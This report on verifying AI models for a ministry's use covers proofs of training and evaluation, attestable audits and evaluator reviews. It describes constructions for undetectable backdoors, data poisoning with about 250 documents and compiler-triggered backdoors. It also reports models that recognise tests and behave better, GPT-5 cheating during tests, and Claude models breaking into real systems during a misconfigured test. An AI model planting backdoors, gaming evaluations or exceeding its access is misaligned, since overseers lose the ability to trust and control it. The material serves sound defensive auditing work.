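A zero-knowledge proof of training could keep the data secret. But training is a much larger computation than answering a question. At each step, the developer runs the model on some examples, works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. The proof has to cover all three operations at every step, and a training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

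Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves such steps for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Srivastava and colleagues report that it takes 22 minutes to prove one step with 16 images, while *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15 minutes per step. Even at the lower figure, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years.

Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove if the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that the VeriLoRA system proves one step of LoRA training for a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds. At that rate, a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take about three days to prove on one chip.

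zkLLMPoT has "proof of training" in its name, but Liang and colleagues chose not to prove the training at all. They prove what it achieved:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next token of a text, and the range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights give the stated score.

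The order matters because a developer that knew the texts in advance could train the model on them. The proof uses sumcheck and lookup tables, as proofs of inference do, and the computation it requires does not depend on how long the training took. In benchmarks on texts of 512 tokens, proving the model's main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second.

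If the ministry suspects that the ally trained its model on the ministry's confidential reports, it could submit one and ask for a proof of how well the model predicts the report's words. An unusually good score is the standard sign that a model has memorised a text. But such a proof describes only the model's behaviour on the texts the auditor chose, not how the developer trained it.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

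Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to make the training of the largest models verifiable, so that governments could enforce rules or treaties about it. They cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Their design avoids most of this cost by proving only randomly chosen steps.

Before training starts, the developer publishes

h = H(H(A) ‖ R(D) ‖ R(W₀))

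where A is a description of the architecture and the training procedure, D the data, and W₀ the starting weights. R is the root of a Merkle tree, the structure of paired hashes described earlier, which lets the developer prove later that a particular record belongs to D without revealing the others. During training, the developer's chips also hash some of the intermediate results of each layer at every step.

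The developer produces all these hashes itself, so it could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. To prevent this, the auditor attaches devices to the network cables between the machines to hash the passing data independently. When the auditor picks a step, the developer reloads the saved weights, repeats the step, and proves in zero knowledge that the results match both its own hashes and those from the cables. Unlike the proofs in earlier systems, this one would cover the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually carried out.

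The cost estimates assume a training run like Llama 3.1's, with 405 billion weights and a $100 million budget. Making the chips' results exactly repeatable would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million, and hashing would add $0.5 million to $1.5 million. A full copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so storing the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is cheap at this scale. Altogether, training would cost about 2% to 10% more, not counting the proofs themselves. Having an auditor retrain the model would cost about as much as the original run.

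Nobody has built the system. The repeatability figure is extrapolated from a model with seven billion weights on eight chips. The team lists 13 open problems and expects a working prototype in about three years. The first version would also leave out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Both are now central to how leading developers build AI.

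| Method | Model size | What the check covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | the whole run, by retraining | a second training run |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | one training step | 15 to 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | one step of LoRA fine-tuning | about 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | a score on the auditor's texts | 131 seconds for the main operations |
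| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 405 billion, on paper | random steps of the first, longest phase of training | an estimated 2% to 10% of the training budget, plus proofs |

Most of this evidence has to be recorded during training. If the ally's contractor kept no hashes, checkpoints or logs, the ministry cannot obtain them now. It can still ask for a zkLLMPoT-style proof, which needs only the finished weights, and it can require these records for the next version of the model.

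### Faithful training on bad data

Suppose the contractor did keep complete records, and a perfect proof covers every step. The proof establishes that

W = Train(A, D, W₀, s)

where W is the finished model and s the random seed. It rules out undeclared data and undeclared steps. But D is whatever the contractor committed to. If D contains 250 doctored incident reports that play down threats from one country, the stated procedure will learn from them just as it learns from the rest. The contractor gets a backdoored model and a valid proof, without having cheated in any step that the proof covers.

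The contractor may not know that the training data was poisoned. ASD's ACSC warns that poisoned data is hard to detect in large datasets, especially if it was poisoned at the source, and states that hostile actors are already poisoning training data.

The Merkle tree lets an auditor inspect a random sample of D, because the ally would have to show the records it had committed to. If D holds ten million reports and 250 of them are doctored, a sample of 10,000 has a 22% chance of including at least one. The auditor would then have to recognise, among 10,000 reports, one that was carefully written to look ordinary. The ally could instead prove that every record passed a stated filter, for example that it came from an approved source. That would keep out crude additions, but not false reports from an approved source.

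A commitment to the data is more useful once somebody knows what to look for. If the ally later learns that one of its informants was working for the other side, it can search D for that informant's reports, and the commitment stops the ally from quietly removing them first. Maruseac hopes to feed such signed records into a tool called GUAC, which could then list every model in service that was trained on the bad data.

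## Linking a safety evaluation to the model in service

Complete training records help an auditor search for bad data, but someone still has to test how the finished model behaves. A client usually learns about such tests from a report, which describes models as of a particular date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after that date, so anyone who relied on the report when using Opus 5 was assuming that its findings applied to that model too. Even for a model the report covers, a client needs evidence that the same model is answering its requests and that the developer ran the tests as described.

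Suppose the ally tells the ministry that evaluators tried its model on 200 old incident reports and that it rated 164 of them (82%) correctly. Before the ministry can apply that figure to tomorrow's rating, several links have to hold:

| Link | How it can fail | What would secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | The developer trained the model on the questions | Secret tests, with a hash that the evaluators publish beforehand |
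| Evaluated weights | The evaluators received a special, better-behaved model | A commitment to the weights before the test |
| Score | Somebody invented the result or left out bad answers | A zero-knowledge proof of the score, or a test run in attested hardware |
| Deployed weights | The ally serves a different model | A proof or attestation for each reply, against the same commitment |
| Prompt and filters | The ally changes them after the test | A commitment to them, or attestation of the files that contain them |

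Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to test something other than the served system. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that ship with released models, which gives a better idea of what a model could do if somebody got around them. But the ministry receives ratings from the model with its prompt and filters in place, so it also needs a score for that combination.

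### Proving a score without showing the weights

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration of a proven test score for many kinds of model. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.) Their method works as follows:

1. The developer translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions. From this list it creates a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
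2. It runs the model on a chosen dataset in the ordinary way and records the answers.
3. For each answer, it proves that a model with a particular weight hash produced it.
4. It publishes the proofs and the score.
5. Later, a client that doubts a reply can challenge the developer to prove that weights with the same hash produce that reply. A developer that cannot do so fails the challenge.

In the notation used earlier, the published proof establishes that there are weights W for which

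commit(W) = c and (1/N) Σ [F(W, xᵢ, rᵢ) = yᵢ] = s

Here xᵢ is one of the N test questions, yᵢ is its correct answer, and the square bracket equals 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For the ministry, N is 200 and s is 0.82. A challenge uses the same c, which links the doubtful reply to the model that was scored.

The first demonstration worked only for very small models:

| Model | Parameters | Time per proof | Size of the proving key |
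|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a small transformer) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

nanoGPT has a quarter as many parameters as the image generator but took 20 times as long, partly because it performs about four times as many operations. Each nanoGPT proof covers a single token. A test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would therefore have taken 32 days on one machine. At FlashProve's speed of about a minute per token, the same test on a model with 400 billion parameters would take about 16 hours on one GPU, provided each question fits within the system's limit on length.

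South and colleagues suggest that the developer can reply at once and supply the proof seconds or minutes later, or only when a client challenges a reply. A challenge covers only that reply, but random challenges work as spot checks on the rest.

A proven score can still mislead if the developer chooses what to publish. Suppose the ally commits to 20 equally good models, each of which rates 75% of incidents correctly in the long run. On a test of 200 reports, luck will typically lift the best of them to about 81%. If the ally publishes only that result, the proof is valid but the score overstates the model's accuracy. The ministry should insist that the ally name one model before seeing the tests. The ministry should also fix the random numbers in advance, or the ally could repeat the test with new ones until the score improves.

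An average can also hide a weakness, as in South and colleagues' example of a face-recognition system that is less accurate for some groups of people. If the developer publishes a proof for every answer, anyone can calculate the accuracy for each group, but competitors can use the answers to train a copy of the model. A more elaborate proof reveals only the score. The ministry could ask for separate scores on reports about ports, power stations and so on, which would reveal much less than the individual answers.

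### Secret tests on secret weights

An auditor may want to keep its questions secret from the developer, and the developer its weights from the auditor. The two then need a place to bring them together. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a trusted execution environment for this:

1. The environment starts and attests to the software it is running.
2. The auditor encrypts its questions and scoring program so that only this environment can read them. The developer does the same with its weights.
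3. The environment runs the tests and releases one overall result.
4. It signs a statement that joins this result to the hashes of the weights, questions and scoring program, and publishes the statement in a public log.
5. When the developer later serves the model, a protected environment fetches the statement, hashes the weights it has loaded, and stops if the hashes differ.
6. Each reply comes with a signed record that links it to the client's prompt, the model and the test result.

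The evaluation runs without showing the auditor the weights or the developer the questions. Because the client cannot judge the questions and the scoring program from their hashes, a regulator approves both beforehand.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use only CPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, while an unprotected GPU produced 202. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version for confidential GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the confidential GPUs described earlier lost at most 40% of their throughput.

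Memory limits forced the team to quantize the model to 4 bits. The quantized model answered 51.4% of a set of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit model on the GPU, which could also take in longer texts. The protocol lets a developer run the audit on a quantized copy and serve the full model, with an attestation that the copy was made from the full model. This is a weak point because the two models can still behave differently, especially if somebody has planted behaviour that appears in only one number format. A client should accept an audit only of the version it will use.

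The parties could depend less on any one hardware maker by repeating the audit on machines from several makers, since one genuine result is enough to expose a forged one. But each extra machine holds the secret weights and questions, and a single compromised machine could leak them.

### Relying on an evaluator who has seen more

Clients of the leading developers get most of their assurance from people who have read confidential evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. On 20 October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and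 call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A client that had read only the public version would probably have overrated that monitoring.

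The reason for a safety verdict matters to a client as much as the verdict. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't very capable, the finding doesn't apply to a stronger model the developer releases later.

METR sometimes disagrees with the company whose work it reviews. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a November review of the corresponding section of the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

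Reviewers who work from a developer's documents miss what those documents leave out. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Preparing for an outside reviewer led Anthropic to the fourth incident, though staff might have found it anyway.

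A client that relies on METR has to trust METR's judgement and the material Anthropic gave it. The client must also assume that the model behind the API is one the review covers. Anthropic could support this assumption with few resources by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the weights of each model in its risk report and proving that some API replies came from those weights.

### Models that recognise a test

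A commitment prevents a provider from switching to a better-behaved model when it notices an audit. It doesn't help if the model itself detects the audit and behaves better. The same weights would produce both the good and the bad behaviour, so every proof and attestation would still be valid.

A little arithmetic shows how much this can distort a test. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction b of ordinary requests, but recognises a fraction r of test questions and answers all of those well. The evaluators then see harmful answers at the rate

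(1 − r) × b

If the model gives harmful answers to 1% of the questions it doesn't recognise as tests (b = 1%) and it recognises none, 300 questions have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. If it recognises 90% of the questions, the chance falls to 26%, and the evaluators need about 3,000 questions to get back to 95%. If it recognises them all, no number of questions is enough. Evaluators can't simply correct for this, because they don't know r, the share of questions the model recognises.

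Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, "may be more prevalent than we believe". Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

The four cybersecurity incidents show that confusion between tests and reality can also cause harm directly. The evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, where it broke into real systems. Claude might have done the same even if it had known the truth. Evaluators should still be careful about telling a model that nothing it does is real, because the statement may be false and the model's behaviour under that instruction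 may be a poor guide to its behaviour in service.

One response is to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how it used AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote during tests. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved. It also depends on the model writing down what it is really doing, and on access to the reasoning, which many providers hide from ordinary clients or only summarize.

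Evaluators can also build tests from real work. CertClaim did this, and a text classifier could not recognise its audits. The classifier stood in for a suspicious provider, but a model could use the same clues to tell that it is being tested. The ministry is well placed to build such tests because its old incident reports look just like its new ones. It should choose incidents that happened after the model was trained, so that the model cannot recognise them and recall how they ended.

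### How much an auditor has to see

All these difficulties are worse for an auditor who can only send questions and read answers, as Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They distinguish this black-box access from white-box access, which includes the weights and the model's internal numbers, and from outside-the-box access, which covers the training methods, data, documentation and internal test results.

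An auditor with text alone has to guess which inputs might cause trouble, but one with the weights can run a program that calculates how each small change to the input would affect the output and follows the changes that make a harmful answer more likely. The lineage test TCF uses this kind of search to find its strings. An auditor with the weights can also train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities it did not show, or look inside it for planted objectives. The documents help the auditor decide where to look. If the ally's training data contained many reports from one informant, for example, the auditor could concentrate on the country that informant covered.

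Developers have reasons to refuse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing resources and training, is commercially sensitive. The ally has similar worries. In response to these concerns, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

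METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

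Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, considers this a serious problem. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could interpret the evidence themselves and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. But deeper access gives evaluators more of the material that a developer least wants published.

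Protected hardware could ease this conflict for tests that need the weights. An auditor's program could run the white-box searches on the hardware that holds the weights and release only an agreed result, although Schnabl and colleagues tried this only with ordinary benchmarks. Someone whom both sides accept would still have to review the training records and talk to staff. If the two governments appoint such a person, the ministry should ask for a statement of what the ally removed from the final report and whether any conclusion depended on the removed material.

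## Hidden behaviour that testing can miss

Suppose the ministry has a valid proof that the tested weights produced each rating. If those weights contain a backdoor, the proof shows only that the server ran them correctly, including the backdoor.

Evaluators can look for a backdoor by trying many incident reports, but they can try only a tiny share of all possible ones. A developer can make the trigger so rare that the model's test scores don't change. Cryptographers have worked out, for some kinds of model, whether a cleverer search could still find the trigger.

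### Triggers that work like signatures

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal. Their theorem covers classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, much as the ally's model sorts reports into "high", "medium" and "low". The developer keeps a secret key and produces a model that behaves like an honestly trained one. With the key, the developer can change any input very slightly so that the model gives a different answer. In a loan application, the change might affect only the last digits of the amount requested.

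A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model h′ from the original model h by sending inputs and reading the answers. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. The developer adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The check overrides the model's answer when the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs don't contain a valid signature, so the model answers them as it did before.

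If a random input has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of passing the check, testers who tried a billion inputs every second for a century would have about one chance in a hundred billion billion of finding one that works. A cleverer search wouldn't help, because any method that found a working input would have forged a signature. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them too.

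The ministry's incident reports could easily carry such a trigger, because they quote log entries that an intruder can partly control. Catching one attack wouldn't prevent the next. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that seeing examples of triggering inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

### When the tester has the weights

An inspector with the weights might notice the signature check, which this construction does not hide, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

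White-box undetectability is a stronger property, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the two models apart even with every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that a tester with this access can also run every test available to an outsider. Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability only for simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The developer trains the model on the agreed data with the agreed procedure and tampers only with those random numbers, hiding in them a pattern that serves as the key.

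The proof for one type of network assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. These problems involve finding short distances in a regular, many-dimensional grid of points, and they also underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The proof for the other type assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can detect a faint pattern confined to a few of many dimensions.

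Mathematicians have not proved either assumption. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note written by ChatGPT with Smart's prompting, derives faster attacks on some structured lattice problems under stated conditions, but does not claim a practical attack. The attacks take less than exponential time, but they can still take far too long to count as "efficient", so they do not refute the undetectability theorem.

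Another weakness of the lattice-based backdoor is that it gives its owner no special power, even though it stays hidden. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key holder's.

Their own construction does give the owner such power, and it works for deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences. The key is a change the owner can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. A security system might then treat two very different inputs as a match. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, even a tester with unlimited computing power can beat guessing by only about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

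Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended white-box undetectability to the kinds of image classifiers people use. They start with a trained model and hide a faint signal under random noise in some of its weights. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Across all experiments, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing.

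Their theorem compares the backdoored model with a clean copy that also contains added noise. A client with the original file would see at once that the hashes differed. The backdoor also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a client might notice if it knew the original's accuracy. For language models, Choudhary and colleagues cite a white-box construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, but it depends on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

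| Construction | Models covered | What the tester has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | any classifier | answers to queries | one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | networks with one hidden layer | weights and training data | lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a fixed random first layer | weights | none for hiding the backdoor, but lattice-type problems must be hard to stop others from exploiting it |
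| Choudhary and colleagues | trained image classifiers | weights | sparse PCA is hard |

The ministry can only send queries, so a dishonest developer would need nothing beyond the first construction and its modest assumption.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a client can neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

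They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gets a random 15% of its calculations wrong. Suppose it works modulo 97, and the user wants to know 20 + 30 but worries that somebody has tampered with that particular sum. The user picks a random number, say 45, and asks for three other results:

1. 20 + 45, which is 65.
2. 30 − 45, which is 82 modulo 97.
3. 65 + 82, which is 50 modulo 97.

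The three answers are all right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct. The program never receives the user's actual question, so an error planted in its answer to that question has no effect.

A similar method works for a model if the right answer is close to a linear function of the input. The client chooses two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the real one, asks the model about both, and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the answer for the real one. It does this several times and takes the median estimate. The developer can't corrupt the model's answers to many of the random inputs, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test. The client needs only an API. More input variables don't require more queries, but the error can grow in proportion to the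 number of variables. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

No known formula of this kind connects the text of an incident report to the chance of an attack, so the ministry can't rely on these theorems. It could still rewrite each report in a standard form, with its own wording, uniform spelling and rounded times, before sending it to the ally. This would destroy many triggers that depend on small details.

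The 2022 paper shows the limits of a related defence, in which the client adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the answers. The defence works if the noise is larger than the change that sets off the backdoor, but a developer that knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. For the same reason, the ministry should keep its rewriting rules secret, though a trigger based on the reported facts would still get through.

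A client that has the weights could instead train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. This may fail too. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that standard further training doesn't change it.

A proof of training can be valid even when the model contains a random-feature backdoor. The developer runs the stated procedure on the stated data, but hides the backdoor in its choice of random numbers. The ally should therefore not let its contractor choose those numbers alone. The ally could supply them itself, or several parties could generate them together.

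### How hidden behaviour gets in

An honest developer can still produce a model with a backdoor if someone else has planted malicious documents in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included such documents. They report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor at every model size. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so the malicious documents made up a far smaller share of the largest set.

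Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of documents mattered more than the percentage when they poisoned fine-tuning data. The leading models have far more than 13 billion weights, so the pattern might not hold for them, but developers can't count on the volume of their data to prevent poisoning.

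Poisoned data cannot plant every kind of trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through labels that tell the model whether each example contains the trigger. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model the trigger, an investigator with 1,000 such examples can run the same training procedure and get a program that recognises the trigger. Such an attacker therefore can't plant a trigger that is too complex for any efficient procedure to learn.

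Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the investigator's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply to a developer who writes the trigger directly into the weights, as in the signature construction. It also assumes that the investigator already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, so it doesn't help anyone find the first one. If the ally had suffered a poisoning attack and collected enough examples, it could rebuild the rule and search its old reports for others.

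A backdoor can also depend on how the provider runs the model. Engineers often test a downloaded model with plain, slow software and then serve it with faster software that rounds numbers slightly differently. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, changed the weights of seven open models so that these tiny differences switched on a planted behaviour when the prompt contained a trigger word. In the main comparison, prompts with the trigger word got a harmless answer 89.5% of the time in the plain software, and the attacker's answer 86.0% of the time after a standard compiler had optimised the model.

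Across all the experiments, the attack's average success rate ranged from 61.7% (with a method that speeds up commands to the GPU) to 95.4% (with 8-bit quantization). It fell to 55.3% when the team moved models prepared for the compiler to the serving program vLLM. The hiding was also imperfect, as one model gave the wrong answer to 45% of the medical prompts with the trigger word even under plain execution. All the models had at most about eight billion weights, and the tasks were choices between two options.

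Of three defences, adding noise to the inputs cut the attack's average success rate from 85.0% to 47.1%. Calculating with more digits left it at 77.1%, but made the bad behaviour much easier to see during testing. Retraining the later layers on a small trusted dataset reduced the rate to 2% or less in every model, but only the provider can retrain a closed model this way.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studied backdoors triggered by quantization alone. The effect was weak in one of the architectures, and the tampering lowered some benchmark scores, which might reveal it. An audit of the ally's model should therefore use the same compiler, serving software and number format as the live service.

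### Traits passed on through harmless-looking text

The ministry might want to reduce its dependence on the ally by training a small model of its own on the ally's replies. In doing so, it could pick up tendencies that are nowhere to be seen in the text. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment:

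1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats.
2. They have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. They train a second model, the student, on these numbers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers that it loves cats.

The numbers contain no references to cats, so a filter that searches the training data for the trait finds nothing. Cloud and colleagues reliably produced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in the even smaller Gemma 3 4B.

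The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, a client might avoid the problem by using another training method. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the effect in the GPT models. The ministry should test its own model's behaviour after training, even if it has read every line of the training text.

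### An auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a secret goal, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the goal was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

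The result supports the argument by Casper and colleagues that auditors need more than a model's answers to their questions. However, the experiment was small, and a single failure could have been bad luck. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the game does not show how much the weights alone would have helped. Also, nobody had used cryptography to hide the goal. An audit that finds nothing in the ally's model would therefore be more reassuring about accidental flaws than about deliberate sabotage by an expert.

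### DeepSeek and politically sensitive words

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, reports that the widely used Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. These subjects had nothing to do with the programming task.

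TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes an experiment in which testers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of added words and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. Some additions were neutral, such as "for a financial institution", and others were political, such as "run by Uyghurs". The testers scored each reply from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

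Lawfare reports that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained vulnerabilities when nothing was added to the prompt, compared with 16% for a Western open model. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure for severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%, according to The Hacker News. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, while CrowdStrike's headline figure is "up to 50%".

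Each set of words received 250 replies, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable replies, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Chance would rarely produce such a gap in a single comparison, but with 121 sets, the worst would probably reach about 25% even if none had any effect. The stronger evidence is that related terms (Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong) all made the code worse.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike's preferred explanation, quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, is emergent misalignment, in which training for one purpose causes bad behaviour elsewhere. DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's views, and the model may have learned to associate certain names with something negative, which then affected its code. VentureBeat is harsher and accuses DeepSeek of "weaponizing"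 compliance with Chinese regulations. It also reports that the censorship is in the model's weights, not in an outside filter.

Lawfare reports that DeepSeek was more likely to write insecure code when testers added context to the prompt, and "particularly" when the context was political. Unusual or distracting details of any kind might therefore explain some of the decline in code security. These tests don't establish the cause, even though the model's weights are public.

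The cause matters less to a client than whether the same thing will happen in its own work. CrowdStrike stresses that the words lower the average quality of the code over many replies, but do not make it insecure every time. In comments published by SecurityBrief UK, CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough.

The ministry could run such a test through the API by taking old incident reports, changing only the name of the country suspected of the attack, and comparing the ratings. Detecting a difference as large as 19% versus 27.2% would take about 410 ratings for each country, or fewer if the ministry compared them report by report. It should start with the countries that have the most reason to interfere with the model, because the test can only find triggers that somebody thinks to try.

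## Comparing the answers of several models

To cross-check an answer, the client puts the same question to several models, acts if they agree or takes the majority answer, and sends disagreements to people. This requires nothing from the provider except the answer. It can catch honest mistakes, and it can also expose a trigger that the ministry never thought to test. A second model built by people with no connection to the ally's contractor probably lacks that trigger, so a planted "low" from the first model would conflict with the second model's "high".

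This works well only if the models make their mistakes on different questions.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose the ministry asks three models whether an attack will happen within three days, yes or no, and each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or all three are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

All three models agree in 73% of cases, and only about one in 730 of these answers is wrong. People have to review the other 27%.

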